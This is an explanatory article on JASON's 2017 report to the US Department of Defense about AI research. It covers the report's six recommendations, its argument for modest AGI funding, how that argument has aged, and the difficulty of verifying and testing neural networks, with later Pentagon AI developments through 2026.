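# JASON's 2017 recommendations to the US Department of Defense on artificial intelligence

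## What JASON was asked and what it recommended

JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) is an unclassified study of artificial intelligence (AI) research for the US Department of Defense (DoD). JASON, founded in 1960, is an independent group of mostly academic scientists that carries out studies requested by US government agencies. In this study, JASON explained how the AI of 2016 worked, judged how well it suited military use, and made six recommendations about which research DoD should fund, how to make AI dependable, and what data, computing and chips to provide.

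### The group and its sponsor

JASON is named after the leader of the Argonauts in Greek myth. In 2019 it had about 40 members, wrote 12 to 15 reports a year and cost taxpayers about $7 million a year, according to *JASON and the Bureaucrats*, an analysis by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight. The non-profit MITRE Corporation handles the administration, and the members do most of their work in the summer. Members choose new members themselves. The Federation of American Scientists wrote in *JASON Abides* that this helps protect the group from political appointments but doesn't guarantee that it will be right. Most JASON reports are classified or otherwise restricted, but the AI study is public.

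The Department moved to end JASON's contract in spring 2019, and the National Nuclear Security Administration provided funding. That December, Congress required the Department to keep a contract with the group and to give 180 days' notice before ending one. Thomas reported these events in *Congress Passes National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2020* (2019). JASON is still active, and its *Plutonium Aging* (2026), on the plutonium cores of US nuclear weapons, is dated 25 March 2026.

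Stephen Welby, then Assistant Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, sponsored the AI study. His office wanted it because defence officials were discussing a "Third Offset Strategy", a plan to gain a technological advantage over near-peer adversaries, as the United States had done earlier with nuclear weapons and then with precision-guided munitions. The elements of the strategy that Welby presented to JASON all used AI. They included learning systems that react faster than people can, joint decision-making by people and machines, and autonomous weapons that keep working under cyber and electronic attack.

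### The questions in the statement of work

The sponsor began its statement of work, which JASON printed as an appendix, by saying that intelligent robotic systems worked reasonably well in narrow, structured settings but adapted poorly to the open and uncertain environments that matter most to the Department. To address this, the office proposed developing a science base for artificial general intelligence (AGI). David Han, the official who arranged the briefings, titled his opening talk "JASON Study on Artificial General Intelligence".

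JASON used AGI to mean a research area within AI, small in staff and funding, that seeks to build machines able to perform any task a human might do. The rest of AI aims at specific tasks. JASON defined the larger field by the people who work in it, namely computer scientists in computer vision, natural language processing, robotics, search and planning, multi-agent systems, social media analysis, and knowledge representation and reasoning, with machine learning as the common foundation. Elsewhere in the study, JASON also described AGI as the ability to hold long-term goals and intent of its own. JASON did not distinguish between these two senses, although a machine might do every human task without setting itself a goal.

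The office asked JASON four questions about the state of AGI. JASON described them as "yes/no" questions but answered only some of them with a yes or a no.

The office first asked whether researchers had made the breakthroughs needed for machines to acquire knowledge in a general way. JASON answered, "Generally speaking, no," and said that progress, though enormous, came one domain at a time. The office then asked about reasoning, planning and problem-solving in large, uncertain domains that a system knows only in part. JASON cited self-driving vehicles in cities as a success of current methods, but added that nobody had achieved this by creating elements of general intelligence.

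The third question was whether scientists understood human social cognition well enough to design systems that users would trust, and to let a system represent its users' goals, plans and perspective. JASON answered no to the first part but saw considerable potential in the second.

In its last question, the office took up a January 2015 open letter on AI, whose signatories included Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. It asked whether anyone could verify and validate AI agents, that is, establish that they do what people want. JASON called verification and validation "at present, immature" and saw an opportunity for the Department to help make AI a true engineering discipline. This answer became the second of JASON's six recommendations.

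### What JASON had to go on

JASON looked only at 6.1 research, the Department's budget category for basic research. Its members heard 17 briefings on 27 and 28 June and 6 July 2016. Nine of the speakers came from universities and six from the Department and its research agencies and laboratories. The other two were Peter Norvig of Google and Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation. Every briefing was unclassified, and JASON said it had received none on the Department's development efforts or its programs of record, the established programs for developing and buying equipment.

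This evidence supports JASON's advice about research better than its advice about the Department's own practices. JASON could ask researchers which methods were advancing and why, but it had little more than general knowledge about whether a weapons programme already saved its sensor data or how a test range dealt with a learning system. The recommendations therefore record what a group of outside scientists thought the Department needed. They are a poor guide to what it lacked in 2016, because some of what JASON recommended may already have existed in programmes it never saw. The evidence is also limited because only one speaker came from industry, although much of the progress in the study came from company laboratories. JASON did, however, draw on those companies' published papers.

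### Deep learning as it stood in 2016

JASON devoted more pages to deep learning, which means training neural networks with many layers on large data sets, than to any other topic. The group explained it from the basics for readers with a technical background but no computer science.

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numerical weights and adds the results and a constant, giving z = Σwᵢxᵢ + b. It then applies a non-linear function to z. Most modern networks use max(0, z), which turns negative values into zero. Without the non-linear function, extra layers would add nothing, because a stack of linear operations is equivalent to a single linear operation. The early networks of the 1950s and 1960s had this defect and could not learn even "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

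Training sets the weights. The network begins with random ones and processes an example that comes with its correct answer, such as a photograph with the label "panda". The training program measures the error E, for instance as half the squared difference between the output and the right answer. An algorithm called back-propagation then works from the last layer to the first and calculates how much each weight contributed to the error. The program shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces it:

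δw = −η ∂E/∂w

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The program repeats this over the whole data set many times until the error stops falling. Running the finished network on new input, with the weights fixed, is called inference and takes much less computation.

All the basic pieces of the method were in place by the 1980s, but it did not become the usual choice for many applications until after 2010. JASON attributed the delay of more than twenty years to a lack of large sets of labelled examples and of hardware fast enough to train on them. Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally designed to process images for displays, supplied the hardware. Back-propagation reduces to matrix algebra, and a GPU does many such calculations in parallel. The turning point came in 2012, when AlexNet, a network trained on GPUs, won a contest on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million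 labelled images. By 2015 the contest's winning network had 152 layers.

The results impressed JASON. Between 2011 and 2015 the error rate on images fell from 25% to about 3%, compared with about 5% for people. JASON called the task image captioning, but the figures match those of the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort pictures into categories and don't write captions. In speech recognition, Google's researchers cut their error rate on single words from 23% in 2013 to 8% in 2015. AI has since advanced well beyond these results, and by late 2026 general-purpose models write software, often finish jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and prove conjectures that had been open for decades.

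JASON was less consistent about what the results meant outside the laboratory. It wrote in its summary that policy now limited self-driving vehicles more than technology did. But in its chapter on defence uses, it described these vehicles as only just becoming acceptable in benign environments and expected autonomous military ground vehicles to take at least a decade of hard work. The second judgement is more careful, and JASON made it with a particular use in mind.

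### The four beliefs of the "dogma"

JASON thought that success had turned deep learning into "a kind of dogma", and it reduced the dogma to four beliefs.

- Use deep neural networks at large scale, and make them convolutional even without knowing why. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, which makes sense when an object can appear anywhere in the picture.
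- Feed in the data as a flat list of numbers, with no structure imposed beforehand. The network will discover whatever structure it needs.
- Train on very large data sets and build in few assumptions. JASON's example was an autopilot: an adherent would not program the laws of aerodynamics into it, but would let the network find them in enough flight data.
- Accept an approximate answer. If the system works, nobody needs to understand how.

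JASON meant the word only partly as a criticism. It acknowledged that people who followed these principles often had unexpectedly powerful successes. But it doubted that the principles would be enough for every problem, and it expected deep networks to become components of larger systems that also used other techniques. AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, already combined neural networks that judged positions with a conventional search through possible moves.

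Much of JASON's advice follows if these beliefs describe how the field worked. If performance depends on scale and labelled data, a defence researcher who has neither cannot take part, so the Department has to supply them. JASON had the most trouble with the fourth belief, because a company can often sell a product that meets 80% of a need, while many military uses require the remaining 20% as well. JASON found deep learning weak on what engineers call the "ilities", which are qualities such as reliability, maintainability, verifiability and resistance to attack.

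### The six recommendations

JASON addressed its recommendations to the Department's senior leadership.

| No. | What JASON recommended that the Department do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Track the most dynamic and rapidly advancing areas of AI through a knowledgeable cadre of staff, and invest in them through a 6.1 research portfolio that is by no means limited to deep learning. |
| 2 | Support the development of a discipline of AI engineering, with established methods for building AI systems, and focus on advancing the ilities for defence missions. |
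| 3 | Keep the AGI portfolio modest, since AGI is not currently advancing rapidly, and give significant support to human augmentation, the use of AI to improve what people can do. |
| 4 | Support the curation and labelling, for research, of its unique mission-related data sets, and save operational data for future research wherever possible. |
| 5 | Create centralised resources for researchers inside and outside the Department, including labelled data and large-scale GPU training platforms, along the lines of MOSIS, a shared chip-making service. |
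| 6 | Survey embedded devices (computers built into other equipment) for potential breakthrough uses of AI and, if any turn up, consider investing in accelerators, chips designed specifically for neural network calculations, to run inference in them. |

The sponsor's request for the study said that the Department must develop the science of AGI. JASON's third recommendation was instead that the Department spend modestly on AGI and give significant support to human augmentation via AI.

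JASON attached no sums, deadlines or responsible offices to any of its six recommendations. It used the words "modest" and "significant" without giving figures, and in the sixth it recommended a survey, with investment to follow only if the survey found something. A reader can therefore tell whether the Department later moved in the direction JASON proposed, but seldom whether it did as much as JASON had in mind.

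The Department did not have to follow the recommendations. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists told Motherboard, for its article *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*, that JASON reports "do not set policy or determine DoD choices", though he also called them highly valued and often influential. In a statement that Motherboard added to the article on 23 January 2017, a Department spokesperson wrote that the Department uses JASON's technical insights to complement its internal assessments when it sets its strategic direction. The spokesperson also wrote that "all reports and recommendations are read and carefully considered" when officials decide on investments in research and in future programs of record.

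The statement describes how the Department treats JASON studies in general. The spokesperson did not accept or reject any of the six recommendations, or promise a formal reply. The internal assessments mentioned in the statement make the study's influence harder to trace, because the Department's own AI specialists, several of whom had briefed JASON, could have reached the same conclusions without JASON.

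## Which AI research the Department should fund

Two of JASON's six recommendations concern which research to fund. The first was to have a knowledgeable cadre and a basic research (6.1) portfolio that went well beyond deep learning. The third was to spend modestly on AGI and give significant support to human augmentation. The state of AI in 2026 supports most of this spending advice but contradicts part of JASON's reasoning about AGI.

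### Fast-moving areas besides deep learning

JASON worried that the success of deep learning was overshadowing other methods that were also advancing quickly. It described four of them.

In reinforcement learning, a program produces its own training data. A researcher gives it a score to maximise and a set of possible actions, then runs it, usually in a simulation. Its first actions achieve little, but it gradually learns which actions raise the score in which situations. JASON's example was a Google DeepMind program that learned to play old Atari video games from the pixels on the screen, without labelled examples of good moves. It did better than people in about half the games.

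A graphical model is a network of uncertain variables, with links that record how the probability of one depends on the others. The user enters the known values, and an algorithm calculates the probabilities of the rest. A robot could use such a model to estimate its position from its sensor readings. Large models have thousands of variables, so researchers look for ways to simplify them. JASON pointed out that a robot may not need to keep re-estimating exact conditions in the distant past and can store a few summary facts instead.

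JASON used "generative model" to mean a program in which a person writes down how the data arise, including the role of chance. (The term now usually refers to deep networks that produce text or images.) For example, Brenden Lake and colleagues wrote a program that draws a character by choosing the number of strokes, their shapes and their positions. The program can also work backwards from an image to the likely strokes, so it can recognise a new character after seeing it once. A deep network can also learn to recognise characters, but it needs many labelled examples of each one.

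JASON also gave a defence example of a generative model. The organisation that monitors the nuclear test ban runs 147 seismic stations, which record many earthquakes and very few nuclear tests. Stuart Russell and colleagues built NET-VISA, which models natural seismic events and looks for events that don't fit the model. According to JASON, NET-VISA was expected to miss about 60% fewer nuclear events than the earlier system, which depended heavily on human labour. Deep learning would have been a poor choice for this task because there were so few real tests to learn from.

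Hybrid systems combine a neural network with other techniques. In one search engine design, a network supplies good guesses in answer to a query, and a logic-based search tree finds exact matches.

JASON then listed areas where it did not expect major advances, including rule-based systems, physics-based models, computation on symbols, and systems that imitate biological cognition. It called this list a subjective judgement and added that neural networks had long been a backwater too. That history is probably the best argument for a cadre, because any list of promising methods goes out of date and the Department needs people who notice when it has.

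JASON's list has a mixed record. Reinforcement learning is now a standard stage in training the leading language models. Hybrids are also common, since many models use conventional software to run searches, execute code or check proofs. Graphical models and hand-written generative models are still useful in specialised work but have not produced advances on the same scale. Deep learning went further than JASON expected. The Department would have missed the main advances if it had moved most of its funding to the alternatives, but JASON guarded against this by keeping deep learning in the recommended portfolio.

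### The case for spending little on AGI

Before forming its view of AGI, JASON heard 17 briefings, seven of which had general or human-level intelligence in their titles. Its argument for that view had four steps.

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov with a modest amount of chess knowledge and an enormous amount of fast, blind search. A *New York Times* article that year predicted that a computer would need something like human intuition to play Go well, and that a victory over a Go champion would show that AI was catching up with human intelligence. AlphaGo, a hybrid system that included reinforcement learning, achieved that victory in 2016. JASON saw no breakthrough in general cognition in either win. In both cases, a specialised machine without general intelligence had done a task that people thought required it.

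JASON separated two meanings of "autonomy". The word can mean freedom of will, including the ability to set one's own goals, or something closer to "automatic", where a machine follows a possibly complex set of rules in response to its sensors. JASON put existing military systems in the second category, including the Samsung SGR-A1, a South Korean robot sentry that can ask a person for a spoken password and shoot if the answer is wrong. In JASON's view, such systems were not even a small step towards AGI, and the Department risked confusing the public by calling them autonomous weapons. The Department has since adopted a more ambitious term, renaming its chief AI office the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026 without changing the mission, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). Some experts consider the term more aspirational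 than accurate, as Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*.

In the third step, JASON considered military need. It reviewed the elements of the Third Offset Strategy, the Department's plan for a technological advantage, and concluded that existing lines of AI research would supply the technology for all of them and that none depended on future advances in AGI. This conclusion supports the spending advice most directly, because it would hold even if JASON had misjudged how quickly AGI was advancing.

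Finally, JASON dismissed the fear of AGI. To most computer scientists, it wrote, the claimed existential threats from AI seemed "at best uninformed". JASON relied on the AI100 study panel, a group of prominent AI researchers who in 2016 had found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind, and cited no survey of computer scientists. The panel was writing about the years up to 2030, so its finding did not rule out later threats. The sponsor had also told JASON in the statement of work that many leading AI researchers were among those with concerns. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, told Motherboard he agreed that existential threats were unlikely in the near term, but he considered autonomous weapons a crucial issue already and wanted an international treaty on them.

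A concession elsewhere in JASON's study weakens the first step. JASON printed a street scene in which a computer vision system could pick out the people, estimate how they were standing and recognise that one was playing an accordion. No machine in 2016 could discuss whether a passer-by was about to put money into the musician's tip bag. But JASON wrote that there was no "clear, bright line" between what the system could do and what people thought required general intelligence, and that a deep learning system might well discuss the tip bag plausibly if it had a data set covering enough human actions. If so, the methods that JASON had set apart from AGI could produce some of AGI's breadth with more data and no new theory of cognition.

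### How the AGI argument has aged

This is largely what happened. Developers trained very large networks on text and images from across the internet, and a single one of the resulting models can discuss the tip bag question, write software, translate, and work on mathematical proofs. AI in 2026 does not match JASON's expectation that the breakthroughs in deep learning would affect AGI "only modestly", or its statement to its sponsor that AI was advancing one domain at a time.

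The lesson JASON drew from chess and Go was valid but limited. The two games showed that a machine can master a hard task without general intelligence. Deep Blue, for example, could only play chess, so its victory was little evidence of general ability. But the games gave no reason to think that the same family of methods would stay narrow once researchers trained it on a broad enough range of material.

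Progress has been less clear on JASON's other sense of AGI, a machine with long-term goals and intent of its own. AI agents now pursue goals for hours or days, but people usually give them those goals. Current systems are therefore much closer to having the range of abilities associated with AGI than to having independent will, and JASON's distinction between the two meanings of autonomy is still useful.

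JASON's description of expert opinion is outdated. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of deep learning, signed a public statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. It would be unfair to call either of them uninformed, though many computer scientists still disagree with them.

JASON's spending advice has held up better than its argument for that advice. General-purpose models came out of deep learning, which JASON told the Department to follow, rather than AGI research, which in 2016 was a small area with its own approaches. A large AGI portfolio in 2017 might well have funded the wrong methods. The advice is harder to apply now, because work that makes the leading models more capable also makes them more general, and a budget office would struggle to separate the two.

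### Human augmentation

JASON called human augmentation a key application for the Department and closer to practical use than AGI. Its report has no chapter on the subject, so most of the reasoning has to be inferred from its discussion of vehicles and its remarks on the Third Offset Strategy, which included assisting people in operations, especially combat. JASON thought some form of driver assistance was more likely than full autonomy. It imagined a convoy in which only the first truck has a driver and the others use that driver's plans and the sensors of every truck. Even this would be difficult, because a traffic light might change when half the convoy had passed, or the driver might take a wrong turn and all the trucks would have to reverse.

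JASON wrote that the Department benefits when technology displaces soldiers from their jobs, so protecting jobs was not its reason for recommending augmentation. It also did not assume that people would welcome the help, noting that some drivers switch off a technically good cruise control because it annoys them.

Assisting people has since become one of the main uses of AI, in the Department and elsewhere. JASON presented AGI as a distant prospect and augmentation as a promising alternative, and did not foresee that the most general systems would provide this assistance. An officer who asks a chatbot to summarise a report, for example, is using a general-purpose model as an assistant.

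### What to take from industry and what to research

JASON expected the Department to use a great deal of commercial and academic work. It assumed that most future military systems would include both commercially derived and defence-specific AI. For image processing, it advised the Department to take publicly available networks that others had trained and retrain only the last few layers on military images. This method, called transfer learning, takes much less effort than training a network from scratch. JASON also used civilian work on self-driving cars to estimate how long autonomous military ground vehicles would take to develop.

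JASON gave two reasons for the Department to keep a strong research programme of its own: to be a "smart buyer", since officials who follow a field can judge what companies offer them, and to support needs unique to the Department. Most of JASON's examples involved using AI in difficult conditions, such as a vehicle driving on a snow-covered road or choosing between old and new lane markings. It thought research could help with these problems, though a lot of hard engineering would have to follow. In its answers to the sponsor, JASON also saw an opportunity for the Department to participate in making AI a dependable engineering discipline.

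JASON's first recommendation covered the most rapidly advancing areas of AI, including deep learning, where companies were very strong. It did not tell the Department to avoid research that companies were already doing. Lisa Porter, a senior research official in the Department, came closer to dividing research between the two in her December 2018 testimony, recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structure, Investments, and Applications* (2019). She argued that companies would fix faults that cost them revenue but would leave some problems alone because they were too hard or irrelevant to their markets. For those problems, she said, the Department needed its own research agencies, national laboratories and academic experts.

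### Research programmes after 2017

The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Department's leadership, proposed an AI centre before JASON published its report. GovAI's *JAIC* dates the proposal to October 2016 and describes it as a call for a well-resourced central organisation for applied research in AI and machine learning. The Board, led by Eric Schmidt of Google's parent company Alphabet, approved it among 11 recommendations on 9 January 2017, according to the U.S. Department of Defense (2017). In June 2018 the Department set up its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which GovAI connects to the Board's proposal. JASON had instead asked for basic research and staff who understood it.

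The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Department, came closer to JASON's advice. In September 2018 it announced AI Next, a campaign of more than $2 billion (DARPA, 2018). Porter told the House Armed Services Committee that this meant roughly $400 million a year for five years. DARPA's criticisms of existing machine learning resembled JASON's. DARPA said it needed large amounts of good training data, adapted poorly to change, came with few guarantees and could not explain its results. DARPA wanted systems that could recognise new situations, adapt to them and work with people as partners in solving problems. The campaign therefore fits the advice to look beyond deep learning and, in part, the advice on augmentation.

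One component, AI Exploration, was a series of quick, risky projects. Researchers were to start within three months of an announcement and establish whether an idea was feasible within 18 months of an award. Porter testified that DARPA had made 16 awards of about $1 million each in a first round, to build physics into machine learning so that it would need less data. JASON had listed purely physical models among the areas unlikely to advance rapidly, but it had also considered hybrid approaches fruitful, and DARPA was funding a hybrid of physical models and machine learning.

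None of this shows that DARPA acted on JASON's advice. John Launchbury, who directed one of DARPA's offices, had briefed JASON in June 2016, so JASON may have got ideas from DARPA. The $2 billion covered existing programmes as well as new ones, so the change was smaller than that figure suggests. DARPA's *AI Next* page now lists the campaign, with some 50 programmes, as complete.

Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, studied what the Department asks for in its research funding calls. They downloaded 46,175 calls from the government's grants website and kept the 7,187 from the Department that were PDF documents, dated from late 2007 to late 2023. To help them choose documents to read closely, they made the collection searchable, grouped calls with nearly identical titles to find recurring programmes, and sorted passages by topic with a statistical model.

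They found that calls for "basic" research often steered applicants towards military uses. The 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship invited "blue sky" research but required it to connect to long-term national security needs. An Army call for basic research on laser sensing suggested field artillery targeting as a use. Other calls covered both basic and applied research, with little distinction between them. They argue that the "basic" label lets academics avoid moral questions about work that serves military ends.

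The study helps explain the 6.1 category, on which JASON's first recommendation depends. JASON wanted research relevant to defence, so it is unlikely to have objected to calls that mention military needs. But a call that names the use in advance may discourage the open-ended work that a broad portfolio is supposed to include. Widder and colleagues describe their examples as indicative and did not measure how common each pattern was. They also studied calls rather than awards, so their work can't show whether the portfolio became more varied after 2017. They report that in 2022 basic and applied research together made up less than 10% of the Department's research and development spending. Basic research received about a third as much as applied research, so its share across all fields was below 2.5%.

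There is less evidence about the cadre of programme officers JASON wanted. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center had nearly 30 people in December 2018 and planned to pair military personnel with experienced data scientists, then return the personnel to their services. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled only three of its 10 posts by February 2026. Neither group manages basic research, so these figures suggest how hard it is for the Department to hire AI specialists, not whether it has the programme officers. In December 2025, Congress authorised defence AI institutes for interdisciplinary research and workforce development in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 224 ("National Security and Defense Artificial Intelligence Institute")* (2025).

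### Agreements with frontier AI companies

By 2025 the most capable AI came from a few companies. In July 2025 the Department made agreements with four of them, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, to develop uses of AI for national security (Albon 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Department described a race "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation" (quoted in GovCIO Media, *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*).

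On 1 May 2026 the Department announced agreements to put commercial models on its classified networks. It first listed Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, SpaceX, NVIDIA and the start-up Reflection, and added Oracle later that day, according to Breaking Defense (2026). In its announcement, carried by Hiru News, the Department wrote that the systems would "augment warfighter decision-making". JASON had recommended augmentation, but here the Department was buying finished products, not funding research.

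Anthropic was missing from the list because of a dispute over safety restrictions on military use (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). By September, the Department had nearly finished moving its classified work off Anthropic's models and had begun deploying versions of frontier models adapted for the military, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

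JASON's case for the Department being a smart buyer is stronger in these conditions, because officials need to compare models they did not build and cannot fully inspect. The dispute also showed that a supplier and the Department may disagree about permitted uses, a problem that technical knowledge alone won't resolve and that JASON had not raised in its argument for a cadre. Using several suppliers reduces the damage when one relationship fails. According to Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, a 2026 White House memorandum told the Department to speed up its adoption of advanced models from multiple vendors.

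### The steering committee on advanced AI

Congress has made AGI a subject for the Department's most senior officials. Senator Mike Rounds proposed an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee in a 2025 bill. Congress enacted a version under a broader name on 18 December 2025, in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). The Congressional Research Service summarised the AI provisions of this annual defence authorisation act, Public Law 119-60, in *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

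Under section 1535, the Secretary of Defense had to establish the committee by 1 April 2026. The Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff chair it, and it must meet at least every three months. It must write a policy for AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that approach or achieve AGI. It must also forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, assess what adversaries are doing, and develop a strategy that covers how people can override such systems. The Deputy Secretary must report to Congress by 31 January 2027 and make the unclassified part public. The section expires at the end of 2027.

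These duties are hard to reconcile with JASON's finding that AGI was at most a small part of AI's relevance to the Department. They don't contradict its advice on spending, because in this section Congress asked for forecasts and policy and provided no money for AGI research. An earlier version of the act had described AGI as systems that could match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks, but Congress left the term undefined, as Lawfare pointed out. The committee will therefore have to decide whether AGI means a machine with a wide range of abilities or one that also sets its own goals.

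## Making AI dependable enough to test and field

In its second recommendation, JASON asked the Department to support a discipline of AI engineering and to concentrate on the "ilities", qualities such as reliability and resistance to attack. It made no separate recommendation on test and evaluation, the process the Department uses to find out whether a system works, and is safe and suitable, before and after fielding it. But the second recommendation also affects testing, because testers can measure a quality such as reliability only if engineers know what it means for a neural network and have some way of producing it.

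### From craft to engineering

JASON took its idea of AI engineering from the computer scientist Mary Shaw, who asked in 1990 whether software engineering was yet an engineering discipline. Shaw described three stages in a field's development. In the craft stage, virtuosos and talented amateurs build things in whatever way works. In the commercial stage, skilled workers make products for sale by following procedures learned from experience. The field becomes professional engineering once it has a supporting science and trained professionals who can analyse a design quantitatively.

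Compilers, the programs that translate human-written code into machine instructions, made this transition from art to rigorous engineering. JASON thought many other areas of commercial software had also become professional engineering since Shaw wrote.

JASON placed AI, and deep learning in particular, early in the commercial stage. Companies already sold products that used deep networks, but developers chose designs mainly because they had performed well before, and in the rush for results they had moved away from disciplined software engineering. JASON cited a 2014 paper's warning of "technical debt": performance had improved faster than anyone's understanding of how to manage and maintain the systems.

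JASON recommended speeding AI through the first two stages. But it doubted that AI would follow software through every stage, because deep networks might be intrinsically hard to engineer in Shaw's sense. If so, research could improve the ilities considerably and still not give the Department the kind of assurance it can have about a compiler.

### Why neural networks are hard to verify

JASON distinguished the code that runs a network from the weights that training produces. Developers can write the code with ordinary software engineering methods if they commit to the effort. The weights are harder to make dependable. A network has millions or billions of them, and their values depend on the training data, the order in which the program processes the data, and the training algorithm. Two networks trained differently for the same job will have different weights and will probably disagree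 on unusual inputs. Nobody can read the weights and predict how the network will respond to every possible input.

The size of the input space makes this worse. A colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels consists of three million numbers, so it is a point in a space of three million dimensions. Most points in that space look like noise. Pictures of faces occupy a tiny part of it, a lower-dimensional surface called a manifold. Moving along this surface can gradually turn a face to one side or change it into someone else's. A network that sorts images has to approximate the shapes of such surfaces.

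JASON argued that these shapes are too intricate for anyone to describe fully, and that it is badly misleading to imagine them as territories on a map, with pandas on one side of a border and gibbons on the other. It illustrated this with a photograph that a network correctly labelled a panda, with 57.7% confidence. Researchers calculated which small change to the pixels would move the image most directly towards "gibbon". When they added this change, which looked like random noise, at a weight of 0.007, the photograph still looked the same to a person, but the network labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

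A single unit shows how such a small change can have a large effect. Suppose the unit adds up three million inputs, each multiplied by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. If someone shifts every input by 0.007, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, the sum increases by 0.007 × 0.01 × 3,000,000 = 210. If the shifts had random signs, most would cancel out and the sum would typically change by only about 0.12. A tester who adds random noise to images could therefore find nothing wrong with a network that an attacker can easily fool.

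JASON concluded that a network with so many dimensions will always have pockets of misclassified images, and that mistakes a company might tolerate would probably be intolerable in defence systems. The panda example doesn't prove that such pockets always exist, or show how often ordinary images fall into them. But the weakness is widespread. Images that fool one network often fool others that do similar work, even if those networks learned from different data, according to *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025), a study by a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. An enemy might therefore be able to prepare an attack without a copy of the military's network.

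Developers can reduce the problem by including such images in the training data. They can also use formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about a system's behavior, to show that a particular network is robust, though the National Academies committee noted that these methods can be hard to apply to large networks. Language models can also hallucinate, giving false answers with the tone and apparent support of correct ones.

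In 2017 JASON thought it was unclear whether the usual methods of software verification and validation would work for AI at all. It called this a potential roadblock for the Department, especially where AI in lethal systems raises questions of liability and accountability. The National Academies committee seems more optimistic. Its formal finding was that assurance practices for human-written software also apply to software that includes machine learning, but the same chapter warned that design and code reviews may provide little evidence about whether a network is safe. The finding and the warning are compatible if the finding applies mainly to the code and the warning to the weights, the distinction JASON drew. The committee recommended a follow-on study of AI's risks and benefits in defence software.

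To get around the problem, JASON suggested making the network one component of a larger system and having other components supervise it. Engineers could then verify the supervising components by normal methods. This works well when a simple program can recognise a bad output, such as a command to fly below a minimum height. It works less well for image recognition, because a program that could reliably tell when the network had mistaken a panda for a gibbon would have to recognise pandas itself.

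### Self-driving cars and the last 20%

JASON used self-driving cars as its main evidence that turning a demonstration into a dependable product takes a lot of work. Developers had spent heavily and logged millions of hours of on-road experiments and training, but still had not finished. Military users might accept somewhat lower safety standards but would probably need better performance.

JASON's summary says that policy limited self-driving cars more than technology did, but JASON also estimated "at least a decade" for military ground vehicles. The two claims make more sense if they describe different parts of driving. By 2016 the cars could manage ordinary driving, which may be what JASON had in mind in the summary. The decade was for handling everything else, including potholes, careless children and windblown rubbish bins. Even so, the summary is misleading, because a government that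 keeps cars off the road until they can handle such cases is responding to a limit of the technology.

### How much testing is enough

Machine learning is statistical, so JASON advised the Department to include error rates in its requirements. Researchers usually train a system on part of their data and measure its accuracy on the rest. They often report precision, the share of the system's detections that are correct, and recall, the share of real targets that it detects. JASON warned that the data may not represent the real world, and that a single score doesn't show that some errors are much worse than others. It therefore wanted testers to check the requirements and also look for weaknesses outside the range of expected behaviour.

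Even a simple error rate can take a great deal of testing to establish. As an illustration, suppose that a system fails with probability p on each trial and that the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p if a system that failed at that rate would have only a 5% chance of passing every trial:

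(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Three hundred trials without a failure are enough to show a failure rate below 1 in 100, but showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. If the system fails once during the test, the testers need about 47,000 trials to support the same claim.

The bound holds only for conditions like those in the test. Thirty thousand trials on dry roads are little help in predicting failures on snow. The trials must also be independent, and 30,000 frames from one video are far from that. The average failure rate is a poor guide when an enemy searches for inputs that cause failure. Simulated trials are cheap, but their results apply to the simulated world.

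Retraining causes a different problem because it changes a model's weights, so earlier test results no longer fully apply. JASON found that most AI models need retraining at least periodically, and counted easy updating as one of the technology's advantages. Engineers once had to build and measure models of each new target before a weapon could recognise it. With machine learning, they can retrain on new pictures instead.

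### Studies and guidance since 2017

Congress and the director of the Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center asked RAND, a non-profit research organisation, to assess how ready the Department was to use AI. Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues (2021) summarised RAND's 2019 assessment in *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence*. They found that verification and testing methods could not ensure the performance and safety of AI systems, especially safety-critical ones. They recommended that the Department advance the science of testing and include a budget for testing in every funded AI project.

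Tarraf and colleagues also estimated that investments made in 2019 would lead to large-scale use within five years for office systems such as health records, in five to ten years for most systems that support missions, such as software that helps people analyse drone video, and after more than ten years for most AI in weapon systems. These are rules of thumb, but the estimate for weapon systems fits JASON's estimate for military vehicles.

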